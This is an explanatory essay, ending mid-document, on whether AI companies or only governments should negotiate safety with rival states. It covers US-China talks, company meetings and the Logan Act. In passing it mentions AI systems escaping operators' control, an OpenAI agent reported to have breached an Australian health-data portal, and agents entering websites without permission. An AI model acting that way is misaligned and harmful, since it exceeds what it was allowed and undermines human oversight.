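# Should AI Companies Negotiate Safety with Rival States, or Only Governments?

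## What counts as negotiating with a rival state

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023 some of them have met experts from Chinese universities and institutes to discuss how these systems might cause harm, and the American and Chinese governments have opened talks of their own. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up an official dialogue on AI and a separate line for alerting each other to incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). People disagree about whether companies should take part in these conversations, partly because the same meeting can be described as a scientific seminar or as private diplomacy.

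A frontier AI developer ("developer" or "company" for short) is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The boundary is informal and moves as models improve. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counted three established American developers: OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their Chinese competitors include Zhipu AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

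Several of the safety problems these companies deal with cross borders, most plainly dangerous capabilities. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments in spring 2026 because it could break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals. An incident, such as a system escaping its operators' control, can begin on one country's servers and do its damage on another's. Testing methods also apply across borders, since a good test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon works on models from any country.

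Theft of models is a more hostile kind of exchange. Olcott, Leahy and colleagues report in *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* that American security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and others of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a competitor's model. Chinese officials reject the accusation. Rival states also compete over the pace of development. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, and a country in front has its own reason not to slow. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States would not slow down because it was "leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

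### A scale of contact

Contact between a developer and people from another country can involve more or less commitment. The six steps here run roughly from least to most.

1. Publishing puts information in front of everyone, rivals included. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, posted an essay of 3,800 words that called for regulation and for pacing the most advanced systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

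2. Briefing means telling a chosen audience and taking its questions. In October 2026 Concordia AI, an AI safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety, as Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reported.

3. Exchanging methods gives each side something it can use. The American and British AI Safety Institutes, for example, ran a joint testing exercise. Between rivals this is touchier. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, and that tests for chemical, biological or nuclear capabilities can expose information that governments guard.

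4. Alerting to an incident means warning the other side about a particular event. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 exists for this. It is untried, and the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* raised the possibility, with COVID-19 as the precedent, that Beijing would close up after a major incident.

5. Parallel promises are undertakings that each party makes for itself. Zhipu AI joined the voluntary corporate pledges of the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, which American developers also signed, although the Chinese government stayed out of the statement between governments. Bucknall and colleagues use the word "coordination" for this pattern of pursuing common goals separately.

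6. Bargaining means that each side offers to do something, or refrain from it, in return for something from the other. In November 2024 the American and Chinese governments agreed that both would keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, by the account of the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that AI makes.

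Dialogue becomes negotiation at the sixth step, when one side makes its promise conditional on what the other does. A practical test is whether the speaker would keep the promise even if the other side did nothing; if not, the speaker is bargaining. *Peace Terms* (Snodderly, 2011), a glossary from the United States Institute of Peace, similarly distinguishes dialogue, an exchange of ideas that seeks mutual understanding, from negotiation, which aims at an agreement and typically involves compromise and concessions. From here on, "safety dialogue" means an exchange of information or views on AI risks in which nobody promises anything. Parallel promises fall between dialogue and negotiation, because the parties make commitments but don't trade them.

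(The two accords under step 6 are not perfect specimens. Either government might have kept AI away from its warheads regardless, in which case the 2024 accord is closer to a pair of parallel promises.)

The September 2026 summit is a clearer example of the difference, because the two governments negotiated on trade but agreed only to talk about AI. They agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, while the White House described the new AI dialogue as a place "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

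Talks can shift from discussing a risk to bargaining. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the American delegation wanted to discuss AI running out of control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and quickly moved to US export controls, where it had something to gain. A listener may also hear a demand when the speaker means only to describe a risk. Jake Sullivan, then US national security advisor, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

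Snodderly uses "prenegotiation" for preliminary talks about a negotiation's format, timetable, participants and sometimes scope. A developer and a Chinese institute are engaged in prenegotiation if they work out together what a future agreement on testing should cover and who should sign it, even if neither has offered anything.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who say safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Dialogue still has a downside, because Beijing presumably gains similar insight into the United States.

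### Tracks and back channels

The scale sorts contacts by what passes between the parties. Diplomats separately classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private persons, such as academics, company scientists and retired officials, and Track 1.5 talks include both groups. The Institute for Regional Security, which convenes Track 1.5 meetings, describes them in *Track 1.5 Diplomacy* as bringing together senior officials and "influential thinkers" on neutral ground. Snodderly records a second meaning of Track 1.5 that matters a good deal for companies, in which officials authorise a private person to negotiate or carry messages for them.

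Both Track 1 and Track 2 meetings can involve negotiation or dialogue. The official AI dialogue of September 2026 is Track 1, and its stated purpose is to exchange views. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023), in *Track 2 Dialogues*, cite the 2003 Geneva Accord, in which Israelis and Palestinians acting unofficially drafted a complete "final status" plan for their conflict, without any power to bind the two sides. Fisher and colleagues also note that people apply the word "dialogue" to everything from grassroots meetings to formal political negotiations, so a meeting's name is poor evidence of what happened there.

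A back channel is a confidential line of talks that runs beside the official one, usually so that the parties can discuss sensitive points in private. In July and October 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua University and other Chinese state institutions in Geneva. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* presented this as a secret channel of diplomacy. The meetings are better described as confidential Track 2 dialogue, because there was no official line for them to run beside until Washington and Beijing began their own AI talks in Switzerland in 2024. Now that an official dialogue exists, an identical meeting would be easier to mistake for a back channel or use as one.

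### When a university is the state

A rival state is a state that competes with the developer's home state for military or technological advantage. For OpenAI that is China, and for DeepSeek it is the United States. "Rival" is a much weaker term than "enemy". American and Chinese researchers, for example, write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

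A state-backed body is a university, institute, association or company that a government funds, directs or can instruct. Funding is the weakest evidence that a body speaks for the government, since most countries pay professors with public money and few of those professors speak for a ministry. Direction is stronger evidence. The power to instruct is the hardest criterion to apply, because a government with enough leverage over the firms on its territory could instruct almost any of them. In 2026, Chinese technology firms declined to meet visiting advisers to the US Congress. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reported that observers took the refusal as a sign of Beijing's growing caution. They were inferring either that the government had instructed the firms or that the firms had guessed what it would want, and the two look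 the same from outside.

A Chinese official could have similar doubts about American companies, though there is at least some public evidence of their independence. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms for military use of its technology and then blacklisted the firm, and Anthropic is fighting the blacklisting in court. Most laboratories in either country never have such an open dispute with their government.

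Whether a meeting with a Chinese university is a meeting with the state depends more on the people than on the institution. It is one in substance if a professor brings a ministry's instructions or will convey its position, but not if the professor is giving a personal view. The difference is hard to tell from outside. Xiao Qian, for example, is vice-dean of Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and her department took part in informal talks with Americans ahead of the September 2026 summit. She told Olcott and colleagues that Chinese safety experts wanted to work with the United States and that Amodei's essay had disappointed them. Her statements do not commit Beijing to anything, and an American listener cannot know whether an official approved them. A company can sensibly assume that officials may hear whatever it tells such a counterpart, and that the counterpart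 cannot promise anything on their behalf.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an engineer at an American developer asks a Chinese visitor whether China would slow down if the United States did. Something like this has happened. Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia AI's international work, said that American researchers were particularly interested in that question. The condition makes it sound like bargaining, but it is only dialogue, because the engineer has offered nothing and controls neither country's pace, and the visitor's answer binds nobody. It would be negotiation if a senior executive said "we would delay our next model if your laboratories delayed theirs", because the executive would be making an offer and could honour it. The engineer's question may still reveal something about what Americans would accept, but that is a separate worry from whether it counts as negotiation.

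A company might announce publicly that it will pause if a foreign competitor does. This is a conditional offer, though it is made by publishing, the mildest step on the scale. Negotiation needs at least two parties, so the announcement alone is best treated as an opening bid, and negotiation starts if the competitor replies with its own terms. If the competitor is state-backed, or if its government decides whether it may pause, the reply may in effect come from the state. Amodei's essay is the nearest real example. He made China no such offer, but publishing was enough to draw a response from its government. He asked American laboratories to slow down and Washington to seek limits with Beijing, and he wanted continued restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese Foreign Ministry then accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives", according to The Insider's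 *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*.

The last case is a chief executive who travels in a president's delegation. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026, as did the head of Boeing, which was pursuing a large sale of aircraft, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. In September the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended the White House dinner during Xi's visit, according to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*. Attendance alone settles very little, because an executive may be there to sell something, to advise the president or only to be seen. Whether the executive is negotiating for the government depends on the mandate. If the president has authorised the executive to sound out or offer terms, the executive is acting for the government, in Snodderly's second sense of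 Track 1.5. Without that authority, an executive can still bargain over the company's own goods, but only within the limits the government sets. Nvidia, for example, can offer to sell chips, but only Washington can permit their export.

### Talking, promising and telling

Asking whether companies or only governments should negotiate safety with a rival state combines three questions. One is who may talk, which concerns the first four steps of the scale and can have a different answer at each. A government might welcome its companies briefing foreign scientists but still forbid them to share a test for biological weapons capabilities.

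Who may make a promise depends on who controls what is being promised. A developer can commit to delaying a model, but it cannot lift an export control, slow down its competitors or commit its country. Those are tasks for national negotiators, the officials a government authorises to bargain for it. The disagreement is over a narrower case than the title question suggests, where a company makes a promise about its own conduct in exchange for a promise from abroad, and the result could change the country's position as well as the company's.

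Who must be told about talks, and when, can be settled separately. By one participant's account, the organisers of the 2023 Geneva meetings briefed American, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Briefing a government falls well short of asking its permission. A government that leaves its companies free to talk may still want to know about a meeting in advance and hear what the other side said.

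## What governments and companies have done since 2023

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July 2023, four months before Washington and Beijing first agreed to discuss AI. The two governments have since held talks, stopped for about eighteen months and resumed as part of their trade negotiations. The companies' contacts are more varied and much harder to document.

### The official channel

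Joe Biden, then US president, and Xi agreed in Woodside, California, in November 2023 that their governments should hold talks about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side quickly turned the discussion to export controls, participants later told the Los Angeles Times. The two governments held no second round while Biden was in office, but he and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

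Little happened for the next year and a half. *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24, links the lack of progress to China's determination to narrow the American lead. The change of administration in Washington presumably made progress harder too. By spring 2026 each government also had a new grievance. The White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying an AI agent tool with Chinese founders.

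Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch a dialogue between their governments. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. This is an easy goal for rivals to start with, because neither government wants a criminal gang to have a model like Mythos, and keeping it from gangs doesn't oblige either government to limit its own work.

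Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, had suggested that the two sides discuss chip exports in separate meetings, which might improve the atmosphere. Instead, they put AI inside their trade talks. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in New York in September 2026, during the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first of the new series, but officials had already held an AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024. Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the same time, Roytburg noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

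The trade mechanism gives the safety talks cabinet-level leaders and a regular calendar, neither of which the 2024 talks had. But the same officials discuss runaway AI and bargain over tariffs, so either side could hold up one subject to gain something on the other. On the American side, the overlap extends to chips. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. If China wanted to tie safety to export controls again, as it did in 2024, it could raise both with Bessent.

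The Washington summit came within days of the New York session. The Chinese foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a dialogue that would meet again in November, and the White House described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two governments did not agree on a name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Washington called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and claimed that Xi had accepted Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text kept "AI". Trump also set limits on the dialogue, telling reporters that he would "rather not integrate" and was "not looking to open it up", since by his estimate the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News.

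The definition of an incident is still open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks.

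Sisson's distinction would matter most in a crisis where outsiders couldn't tell an accident from an attack. In a recent example of such an accident, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in an article quoted by The Straits Times that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking on purpose. A channel limited to confirmed accidents would be little use in the first few hours, before anyone had confirmed what happened.

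The two sides seem to have wanted different things from the November session. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites someone on the Chinese side of the negotiations as saying that time had been very short in September and that the specifics would come in November. The commentary suggests that the governments might first agree on which model behaviour counts as a severe loss of control, then decide which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. It also calls for more countries to be involved in AI governance. Bessent expected a milder agenda, in which the sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

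Bessent's items count as exchanges of methods, the third step of the scale in the previous section. A duty to report within a deadline, with consequences for failing, is much closer to bargaining, because each government would accept it only if the other did. But the commentary isn't an official position, and Beijing may have intended a looser arrangement.

### Shenzhen, and the session due in November

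Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, for the third time that year. Their governments have described the part of the meeting about AI quite differently.

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. China also promised greater cooperation on AI in its official readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The language is general and does not mention armed forces.

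The American claims are more specific and came in interviews and remarks to the press. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, which he counted among the major achievements of the trip. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two descriptions of the agreement from that interview. He first said it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or even software scheduling supply trucks, while the second might cover neither, depending on what "major" means.

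Trump made a broader claim at the White House the same day, saying he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A general or an engineer who wanted to comply with it would therefore have no text to consult. The leaders may still have agreed orally, and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with what Bessent described. But until Beijing confirms the military version, the evidence supports only a shared sentiment about human control, which one American official has reported as a deal.

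At the start of December, there was also no clear evidence that the November dialogue had taken place or been postponed. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026) reported that Bessent said around 10 November that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were still building the direct line for incidents. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News, then reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November. Their teams had held several rounds of contact over the agenda, participants and topics, which Snodderly's glossary calls prenegotiation. A caption in Gilad Abiri's comment piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, still gave only the month of the dialogue.

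A short delay wouldn't mean much in itself. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But a delay does affect how far people can rely on the official channel. The argument that companies should step back because governments now have a working channel is based, so far, on one confirmed session in New York and an incident line that was still being built in November.

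### The companies' meetings

Companies don't publish accounts of their meetings, so most of what outsiders know about private contacts with Chinese institutions comes from journalists who spoke to participants, and often from other outlets repeating their reporting. The Financial Times revealed the Geneva meetings in January 2024, and DailyAI and The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) relayed its findings. Politico first reported Concordia AI's 2026 visit, which Maxwell summarised. Government-hosted events are easier to follow. For example, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* covers the G7 summit of June 2026.

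| Contact | Who took part | Convener | Governments that knew | Subject | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, July and October 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere; Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed bodies | Shaikh Group | American, British and Chinese, by one participant's account | Risks and opportunities of widely used models | No public agreement |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, from October 2023 | Senior scientists, Chinese and Western | The scientists, with non-profit groups | Unclear | Dangers of advanced AI and red lines for it | Joint public statements |
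| Seoul summit, May 2024 | Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Zhipu AI | Britain and South Korea | The hosts and the other governments present | Handling of severe risks | Voluntary pledges by each company |
| G7 summit, Évian, June 2026 | Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce; G7 leaders | France | All G7 members | Regulation, networks and AI infrastructure | No deal with a rival state |
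| UN Security Council, September 2026 | The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic; member states | The Council | All members, including China | Risks of AI | A briefing, with no promises |
| Concordia AI's visit, autumn 2026 | Concordia's leaders; OpenAI technical staff and other employees | Concordia AI met OpenAI at its offices | Unclear | Chinese research, safety concerns and a coordinated slowdown | No public agreement |

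The Shaikh Group, which brought the Geneva participants together, is a private mediation organisation specialising in the Middle East and North Africa. Its founder, Salman Shaikh, said the main aim was to "underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of AI models in wide use. The guest list is better evidence of the purpose than this statement, because organisers naturally describe their own meetings in harmless terms.

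According to DailyAI, the Chinese technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent. Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not take part. The visiting companies were therefore talking mainly to universities and institutes. They could learn how Chinese experts saw the risks, and a well-connected expert could pass their views on to officials. But an agreement for both sides to delay their models would have required a Chinese developer with a model to delay, and the three most obvious candidates were not there.

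Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* presented the Geneva talks as a move towards cooperation on guardrails. None of the published accounts mentions a commitment by any participant. OpenAI and Anthropic did make voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, the month of the first meeting, but to the White House, as The Virginia Star points out.

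The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more academic. The first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, included prominent computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants publish joint statements, and the one from Beijing in March 2024 proposed, among other red lines, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

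The scientists do negotiate in a weak sense, because they have to agree on the wording of these statements. But they sign as individuals and don't commit a company or a state to anything. The statements work more like expert advice signed by people from both countries. A government that later wants a real agreement can use the wording or ignore it.

Concordia AI has carried this sort of information between the two countries for several years. By spring 2024 it had briefed Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by American developers, on the state of AI safety in China. Maxwell reports that DeepMind has also joined discussions hosted by Concordia. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng said that the discussions on the 2026 trip covered Chinese research, safety concerns and possible international coordination to slow the development of more powerful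 systems. Besides visiting OpenAI, the group met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at a private AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the UN General Assembly. Anthropic did not respond to questions.

Maxwell names no official who knew about the visit in advance, but that doesn't prove none did. Such visits were becoming more difficult politically. By mid-November, the United States and nine allied countries had signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China, and two Republican lawmakers had reportedly opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. A company that hosts Chinese visitors in that climate has a practical reason to tell its government first, even if it isn't required to.

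The Seoul summit of May 2024 is the clearest case of an American developer and a Chinese one accepting the same obligations. Each company that signed, including OpenAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promises are independent, so the text doesn't release Zhipu if OpenAI breaks its word. But a company may have signed because its competitors were signing, in which case it was relying on their restraint without having bargained for it.

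In the remaining two contacts in the table, executives met with governments. France invited the companies to the G7 summit at Évian, a move Brookings calls unprecedented, and they joined the leaders for a working lunch. China is not a member of the G7, so this meeting with friendly states is weak evidence of how companies behave with a rival. China does have a permanent seat on the Security Council, so when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026, they were also briefing Beijing, with American diplomats in the same room. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had briefed the Council in July 2023, alongside Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The first Geneva meeting took place that same month, so Anthropic was speaking to Chinese listeners both publicly and confidentially at about the same time.

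Some evidence suggests that unofficial contact has had effects inside China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which leading Chinese institutions launched at the Paris AI summit in early 2025. It finds that senior Chinese figures helped make safety a legitimate policy concern at home, though one ranked below economic growth, by attending the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and signing an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* records a related sign from early 2025, when one of China's seven most senior officials warned at Davos against unchecked AI competition.

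It is hard to credit the companies with this shift in Chinese opinion. Carnegie describes several influences, including domestic priorities, and the events it singles out are a government summit and a public letter. But if those events could shift opinion without anyone trading anything, private meetings might too.

### Where there has been bargaining

The public record of the companies' contacts shows dialogue and, at Seoul, parallel promises, but no bargaining. None of the accounts of Geneva or of Concordia's visit describes a company offering to do something in return for a commitment from the Chinese side.

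Anyone who had offered a deal at these meetings would have had good reason to keep quiet about it, and the first Geneva meeting stayed out of the news for six months. But most of the people there were poorly placed to make one. The largest Chinese companies were absent from Geneva, and Concordia's known audience at OpenAI was technical staff and other employees, who cannot commit the company. So it is fairly likely that no bargaining took place at these meetings, though there is no evidence about any meetings that never reached the press.

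Concordia's conversations about a coordinated slowdown came closest to negotiation. Participants discussed what a future agreement might contain, but they were not able to make one.

Companies have slowed down without any agreement to do so. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay an early stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks to improve safety guardrails, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. As reported, the decision didn't depend on what Chinese developers did.

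Companies under the same government have also found it hard to negotiate over safety. Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #82*). A similar arrangement between an American developer and a Chinese one would face the same commercial worries, plus export controls and mutual suspicion.

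The US and Chinese governments have bargained a good deal since May 2026, but mostly over trade. Under the AI incident channel, each side agrees to warn the other, but neither has to give up a capability. China's turn to export controls in 2024 looks like a failed attempt at a larger bargain. Kyle Chan said before the Shenzhen meeting that a "grand bargain" or an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future, The Straits Times reported. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September 2026 may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. An OpenAI executive was more hopeful, describing themselves just before the summit as "cautiously optimistic" and calling communication between the two countries a "starting place" (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working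 with China*).

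## What the law lets a company say, and to whom

An American company may legally discuss AI safety with Chinese experts, but several statutes, most of them written for other purposes, limit what it may hand over and what it may agree to. The Logan Act of 1799, which politicians often cite against private diplomacy, is the least likely of these laws to lead to a court case. Export controls and competition law create more work for a company's lawyers, and the Chinese participants have strict rules of their own.

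### The Logan Act

In 1798, while the United States and France were fighting an undeclared naval war, a Pennsylvania doctor named George Logan sailed to France on a private peace mission. President John Adams and his allies thought the opposition party was running its own diplomacy, and within months Congress made such missions a crime. As of 10 May 2026, the offence was still in the U.S. Code, under the title *Private correspondence with foreign governments*, with a penalty of up to three years in prison.

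To convict someone under the Logan Act, a prosecutor must prove that a US citizen communicated with a foreign government or its agent without the authority of the United States. The citizen must also have intended either to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat a US measure. The most detailed official reading of the Act is the U.S. Department of Justice's legal opinion *The Logan Act* (2020). The opinion comes from the executive branch, whose power the Act protects, and it doesn't bind the courts.

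Staff from an American developer and professors from Tsinghua might compare their worries about AI, much as they did in Geneva in 2023. Or an American chief executive might offer to delay the company's next model if Chinese laboratories delay theirs.

The Act covers only citizens, wherever they are, so it leaves out a Canadian employee of Cohere and many researchers at American laboratories. However, the U.S. Department of Justice notes that anyone who helps a citizen commit the offence can be punished as if they had committed it themselves. It is less clear whether a company is a citizen. American courts treat corporations as citizens when deciding which court may hear a case, but not under the constitutional clause on citizens' privileges. A prosecutor would probably avoid the problem by charging the executive who made the offer.

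Authority has to come from the executive branch, but it can be informal. In 1961 the department thought that private negotiations with Cuba over prisoners "might be of doubtful legality" if the president had not indicated that he did not object. The department also accepts authority implied by an invitation to join an official mission, which would help an executive travelling in a president's delegation. A briefing that draws no objection, like the one the Geneva organisers reportedly gave, comes close to permission, though a written reply would be safer. The executive offering a slowdown could hardly claim implied permission in autumn 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that Trump was repeatedly rejecting calls to slow AI development at the time.

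The communication must also be directed at a foreign government, officer or agent. Publishing an essay on foreign policy doesn't count, nor does an open letter, unless the circumstances suggest the writer is trying to start an exchange. A private message counts even if nobody answers.

A Tsinghua professor is a harder case, because the Act covers indirect communication but a state salary alone doesn't make someone a government agent. The State Department faced a similar problem in 1917, when it refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm. It objected that hostile governments had given some delegates "at least a quasi-official status". But it promised not to use the Act against unofficial conferences that discussed peace "in the abstract" and did not try to interfere with the terms governments were settling. By that standard, it is safe to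 discuss AI risk in general with professors, but it may not be safe to discuss the terms Washington should accept with a professor who will pass them on to a ministry.

Most of the difficulty lies in the intent requirement. The department reads "disputes or controversies" to mean matters the two governments are handling through diplomacy, including friendly diplomacy. General public debate about a matter isn't enough. In 1962 it advised that private negotiators could bargain for the Cubans captured at the Bay of Pigs, because the two governments were not negotiating over those prisoners.

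The date of a meeting therefore matters. The developers who went to Geneva in 2023 had no official AI talks to interfere with, but that had changed by September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent proposed the plan to Chinese officials on 20 September and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. An American executive who advised those officials that week to hold out for different terms would have been interfering in a live negotiation. On the department's reading, an executive who advised them to accept would have been interfering too, because the Act covers an intent to help the American side as well as an intent to hinder it.

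Asking questions is much safer. When Senator George McGovern visited Cuba in 1975, he said he had come "to listen and learn", and the State Department saw no violation. A company that attends a meeting to learn which risks worry Chinese experts can make the same argument.

The slowdown offer fits the Act better, because the executive wants to change what the other side does. But if a Chinese developer is free to decide for itself, the executive is influencing a company rather than a government. Even if Beijing would decide, the prosecutor must show a dispute over the pace of AI or a concrete American measure that the offer would defeat. Trump's remark that the United States will not slow down is weak evidence of such a measure. A signed agreement or a regulation would be much stronger. The Los Angeles Times reported that his officials were divided over whether to negotiate with China at all,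 which makes it harder to argue that they were already negotiating about pace.

The law exempts citizens who seek redress from a foreign government for an injury that it, its agents or its subjects have caused them. A developer that petitioned Beijing for compensation over the alleged distillation of its models would have a good claim to this exemption, even if the State Department were pursuing the same complaint. A proposal for new rules on distillation would go beyond redress.

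### Two indictments in two centuries

The Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) reports two indictments under the Act since 1799 and no convictions. In 1803 a grand jury indicted Francis Flournoy, a Kentucky farmer, for a newspaper article in favour of a separate western country allied with France. The case went no further, and the Justice Department now thinks that publishing the article did not break the law.

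The second defendant, Jonas Levy, has more in common with a technology executive. He held a rival concession to build a route across southern Mexico and wrote to the Mexican president urging him to reject a treaty that would have favoured another group of Americans. Prosecutors charged him in 1852 (the Congressional Research Service gives 1853) but dropped the case when the Mexican president refused to hand over the letter. A modern prosecutor could have the same trouble proving what was said in a private meeting in Beijing.

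The State Department has been more willing to enforce the Act than prosecutors have, usually by refusing or revoking passports. The Act also does not seem to have discouraged unofficial talks about AI. Just before the September 2026 summit, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described a busy network of dialogues between American and Chinese experts at think tanks and universities.

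A defendant would also have constitutional arguments. The Act punishes speech because of its content, and a federal court in New York wrote in 1964 that "defeat" and "measures" were vague terms, though it didn't need to rule on them. In 1978 a Justice Department task force called the Act "quite possibly unconstitutional". The 2020 opinion disagrees, partly because the Act requires intent, which protects people who do what it prohibits by accident.

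Both sides cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even training and advice to listed terrorist groups. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Court relied on detailed findings by Congress and the executive, which nobody has made for the Logan Act. A prosecution for a Geneva-style meeting would probably fail before a court reached these questions. A secret offer to a Chinese minister, made against the president's express instructions, would be a much better test of them.

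### How far foreign relations belong to the president

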